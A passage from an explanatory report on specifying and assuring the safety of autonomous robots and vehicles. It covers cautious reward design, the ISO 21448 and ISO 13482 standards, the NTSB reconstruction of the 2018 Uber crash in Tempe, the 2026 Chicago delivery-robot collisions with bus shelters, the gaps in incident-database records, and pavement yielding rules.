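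Inverse reward design can also stop a robot from moving. A robot that plans for the worst case needs a reference point for comparing its options. If that reference is its starting position, the robot tries to stay there whenever it is very uncertain about everything else. *Inverse Reward Design* got better results by using typical behaviour in training as the reference, probably because the test maps still resembled the training maps. A home that looks nothing like the training rooms would offer few familiar routes.

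*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that builds on attainable utility preservation and adjusts the penalty weight, and so the level of caution, while the system is in use. It comes with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. For a household robot, this could avoid both a weight too low for a house full of vases and one so high that the robot stays in its dock. But the method needs a person or system to count the undesirable outcomes. A vacuum that counted only what its sensors registered would record no lost earrings, and the adjustment would presumably make it less cautious.

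## Hazard analysis, standards and incident records

A robot vacuum that can't distinguish earrings from crumbs also can't count the earrings it has picked up, so someone has to anticipate this error before the vacuum goes on sale. Car makers have the same problem with much more at stake, and they have a written procedure for dealing with it.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262, an older series of car standards, deals with malfunctions such as failed components and programming errors. It assumes that a vehicle would be safe if everything in it worked as specified. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers cases where a vehicle is unsafe even though everything in it works as specified.

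Such harm has two possible sources. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or mistake in what the engineers asked for. For example, a car can't respond properly to an unusual road sign if nobody put that sign in the specification. A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either can go unnoticed for years until some circumstance, called a *triggering condition*, sets off the harmful behaviour. For the vacuum, the bumper switch is the performance insufficiency and an earring on the carpet is the triggering condition.

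These categories roughly match the rule failures and sensing failures described earlier, while ISO 26262 covers execution failures. The match isn't exact, since a processor that is too slow also counts as a performance insufficiency.

The standard's term "intended functionality" can mislead, because ISO defines it as "specified functionality", which is closer to the design specification than to the ideal specification. According to a note to the definition of intended behaviour, that behaviour might not match what a driver expects.

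Under the standard, engineers sort scenarios by whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The entries below illustrate this with the Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia, which have cameras, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, travel at up to 5 mph and can carry 55 pounds (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The entries are invented and don't come from Uber.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
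|---|---|---|
| Known to the team | An empty, dry pavement | Somebody backs out of a shop doorway in front of the robot |
| Unknown to the team | A window full of moving screens, which happens not to disturb the cameras | A clear glass wall, if nobody has thought of one |

No team can fill in the bottom row for its own robot, because writing a scenario down makes it known. The work is to find hazardous scenarios and then change the robot, or restrict where it goes, until the scenarios are no longer hazardous.

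Suppose the team does think of glass. Ashish Deelip Ghatge, a robotics engineer, told The Food Institute that lidar light either passes through glass or reflects off it, and that stereo cameras need surface texture to work out depth. An ultrasonic sensor can get an echo from glass, but much of the echo bounces away if the robot approaches at a slant. A robot that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs about 1.9 metres to stop from 5 mph, but less than half a metre from 2 mph. The team could mark every bus shelter on the robot's map and have it slow to 2 mph nearby. If the ultrasonic sensor can detect the glass from half a metre away, the scenario is now known and harmless, except at shelters built since the map was last updated.

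Driving the robots is one way to find scenarios that nobody thought of, but it takes a long time. To be 95% confident that serious collisions happen less than once in a million miles, the team needs its robots to cover about three million miles without a serious collision, by the same calculation as for Knightscope's patrol robots. A hundred robots each covering 20 miles a day would need just over four years, and any substantial change to the software would arguably restart the count.

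Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is not enough for anything beyond everyday risks. Engineers also need to understand how the system works internally, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible at present for components that learned from data. They propose surrounding such components with simpler ones that check them. This is hard for perception, since a checker usually has to perceive the world too. A bumper on a delivery robot would be a simple check, but it would detect a pane of glass only when the robot hit it.

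Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that many failures in complex systems come from unexpected interactions between parts that each meet their requirements. Analysts often miss these interactions because they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. For example, analysts who looked only at the Huntington Park robot could have approved its emergency button without checking who would answer the call.

### Two standards and a road between them

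ISO 21448 is written for series-production road vehicles, not pavement robots. Service robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition was for "personal care robots", according to *Robotics* (2024), a page from the German standards body DIN. The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial service robots but not industrial or medical ones. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a final draft in the approval phase.

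The 2024 draft has clauses on collisions, autonomous decisions and stopping. It also treats the sensing of objects separately from the sensing of the surface a robot travels on. The Roomba's trouble with stairs and black rugs would fall under surface sensing. For most hazards, the draft says makers should start with a safer design, then add safeguards and information for users, and finally check that the measures work.

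One annex relates the draft to the 2006 European machinery directive, and another relates it to the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230. Manufacturers could presumably use the finished standard to help show that a robot meets the safety requirements in these laws.

However, the draft sets no requirements for service robots that take part in road traffic (ISO, *Robotics*, 2024). Neither standard therefore covers a delivery robot while it crosses a street, which is probably the most dangerous part of its trip. Its makers can still use the methods of ISO 21448, and have good reason to.

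### The death in Tempe

A good accident investigation does the work of hazard analysis after the event. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's driving system and a human operator on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data and reconstructed what the system had registered.

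| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
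| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system plans a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert |

The car detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact and kept tracking her, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. It treated an unknown object without a history as stationary, and it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane. The woman was walking steadily across the road. A few successive positions are enough to estimate an object's direction, even when its class is unknown. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it.

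The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a marked crossing only if it had consistently classified the person as a pedestrian, which it never did here. The NTSB attributed this to a design that did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. In the terms of the satisfaction argument, Uber had relied on an assertion about where people cross roads that was false for this road. The central reservation had brick paving that looked like a path, next to signs telling people not to cross.

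The software then suppressed braking for one second, as it did in any emergency, to allow time for it to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for a change in braking more abrupt than 5 metres per second cubed. It had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the car would brake up to its limits only if this could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to reduce the speed at which it would hit the person.

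Distances calculated from the NTSB's figures show how much these choices mattered. Under Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 137 feet to stop from 44.6 mph. It was roughly 160 feet away when the lidar first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, so if the system had predicted her path correctly then, the car could have stopped within those limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 73 feet away and travelling at 43.2 mph. The Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at far less than the actual impact speed of 39 mph.

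The one-second delay made sense only if the operator was watching the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The system did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact, well after the delay began. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber could check on its operators afterwards but rarely did, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

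Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies expected the two systems' radars to interfere with each other, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems sent one. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the movement of the woman Uber's car struck. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are encouraging, but they come from the system's manufacturer and assume ideal sensors.

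This was mainly a rule failure by the two questions for sorting failures, because the car reported no sensor or system fault and different rules could have used the same readings to avoid the woman. The NTSB's findings also cover her decision to cross there, possibly affected by drugs, and Arizona's lack of a safety review for test cars. They rule out operator fatigue and the car's mechanical condition. Someone who read only that "the car failed to recognise a pedestrian" might buy a better camera without removing the delay.

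### Two bus shelters in Chicago

Much less is public about two accidents in Chicago in March 2026. On 22 March a delivery robot from Serve Robotics went through the glass of a bus shelter in West Town. Two days later a robot from Coco Robotics hit another shelter further north. As far as the reports show, nobody was hurt.

Serve at first told CBS News that it was investigating the crash, which it called extremely rare, and would pay for the glass. It later said that all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the glass wall, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026). The company then changed how its robots operate near bus shelters and updated their perception software and hardware.

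On that account, the crash looks like a sensing failure. But if the robot had a map showing the shelter, a rule to keep clear of it might have prevented the crash even with the same sensor readings, in which case the rules were also at fault. Video described by Popular Science shows the robot driving almost halfway past the shelter, then suddenly veering into it. Failing to detect the glass would explain why the robot didn't stop, but not by itself why it turned.

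Three sensor systems give less protection if they tend to miss the same obstacles. If each missed one obstacle in 100 and their errors were unrelated, all three would miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if one obstacle in 1,000 is clear glass and all three miss clear glass, they fail together at least once in 1,000. Ghatge's explanation of why lidar and cameras struggle with glass makes such shared failures plausible in general, but he wasn't reporting on an examination of either robot.

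The two crashes looked alike and took place two days apart, but the companies explained them differently. Coco cited muted light and a remote operator's decision to go through the shelter, according to *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, on the website of the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. To judge how much the light and the operator each contributed to Coco's crash, an investigator would need the video the operator saw and a record of the commands sent to the robot.

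The two city departments that run Chicago's robot trial confirmed in a joint statement, reported by Government Technology, that both robots had made "initial contact with the glass within the bus vestibule". The departments said they were in touch with both companies to learn more. Their statement establishes what the robots hit, but not what the robots' software had detected. For the Tempe crash, the public record includes the car's software output 2.6 seconds before impact.

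### What the counts leave out

Coco said it had one such crash in more than a million miles. If the distance was exactly a million miles and crashes happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one crash in 40 million miles to one in 180,000. The figure covers only this kind of crash. The Food Institute mentions reports of overturned Serve robots, a Coco robot in a canal and robots bumping into people, and adds that accident statistics are hard to find.

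Distance isn't always the best denominator for collision rates either. A robot can hit a bus shelter only on a street that has one, so the number of shelters passed would be more informative for this hazard. For collisions with wheelchair users, a better denominator would be the number of encounters with them, which odometers don't record.

Incident counts can mislead without a measure of exposure, such as miles travelled. Suppose robots in one city have four collisions in a year over 400,000 miles, while robots in another have two over 50,000 miles. The second city has fewer collisions, but its rate per mile is four times as high.

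Chicago has not published figures for complaints, near misses or collisions, according to IBTimes Singapore, but that article is unreliable on other points and places the two crashes years apart. Popular Science reports that the city has added a delivery robot category to its 311 complaint service. That should produce better records, but complaints may well rise just because people now have somewhere to send them. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* reports that the official in charge in Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, said complaints were infrequent. This is mildly reassuring, though people who have to step off the kerb for a robot may not report it.

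Incident databases have a similar weakness, because they depend on what journalists write. The AI Incident Database created its entries for both Chicago crashes on 4 July 2026, more than three months after the events. Its entry for the Coco crash, *Incident 1568* (2026), is based on a single news report, as is its entry for the Serve crash. The database lists 25 reports for the Tempe death and 27 for a 2016 collision between a Google car and a bus, which killed nobody. The number of reports evidently reflects novelty more than harm.

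Counting entries doesn't work much better. The AI Incident Database files an incident under an existing entry if the causes, harms and system are the same, so one entry can stand for several events. Other events may have no entry at all. Its page for *Serve Robotics delivery robot* lists two incidents, the bus shelter incident and a low-speed collision with a Waymo robotaxi in December 2024. It doesn't list the collision with a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, which may be filed under another name.

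These databases are still useful for finding scenarios. A team that reads about the Chicago crashes can move glass shelters from "unknown" to "known" before its own robots hit one, and even a single poorly documented report is enough. Estimating how often robots hit glass, or comparing the safety of different companies' robots, requires distances travelled and a consistent definition of a collision. Finding out why a particular robot hit glass requires sensor logs.

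A clean local record can be misleading. The road in Tempe had no recorded pedestrian deaths or injuries in the ten years before the crash, and Uber's cars had driven that 11.2-mile test loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. The ten-year record reflected how human drivers and pedestrians had interacted there, so it couldn't show what would happen with a car whose software wasn't designed for jaywalkers.

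### A duty to give way

Legislators also write specifications for robots, usually without a particular sensor in mind. Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020 classifies delivery robots as pedestrians, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. Drivers must yield to the robots at pedestrian crossings, and the robots must yield to pedestrians and cyclists.

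In Jackson's terms, "give way to pedestrians" is a requirement, but a programmer needs a specification, such as "stop if anything taller than 80 centimetres is within 1.5 metres". The act leaves each company to turn the requirement into a specification. That is probably sensible, since a statute that named a sensor and a distance would soon be out of date, but it means two companies can both claim to comply while their robots behave quite differently.

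A robot that stops doesn't always leave room for people to pass. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide meets a wheelchair user on a pavement 1.5 metres wide. If it stops in the middle, it leaves 45 centimetres on either side, and a wheelchair 70 centimetres wide can't get through. If it first moves to the edge, it leaves 90 centimetres. To move over in time, the robot has to recognise early enough that this person needs more room than somebody on foot. Under the height rule in the previous paragraph, it would treat the two people identically.

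On a narrower pavement neither manoeuvre works. David Rodriguez, co-founder of the delivery company Robot.com, told Next City that robots shouldn't use pavements where they can't pass a person in a wheelchair. A minimum width would make this a good rule to program, but he declined to give one.

A robot may also be unable to tell whether a person in its way needs the space. Carolyn Marvin, the retired professor in the Hindustan Times article, stood in front of an Uber Eats robot in protest until a crowd gathered and somebody called the police, who cited her for disorderly conduct. "I was under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did," she said. A robot's sensors might give much the same readings for Marvin as for a blind person who has stopped to work out where the kerb is. Waiting is a reasonable response to both, because losing 15 minutes to a protester is better than pushing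 past somebody who can't see the robot.

Enforcement has the same difficulty. West Hollywood's new contract with its operators includes penalties for leaving the permitted area and for violating disability access rules. Many cities now require operators to share their robots' locations. An official can use this data to see that a robot has left its permitted area, but would need a picture or a complaint to find out whether a stopped robot left enough room for a wheelchair.
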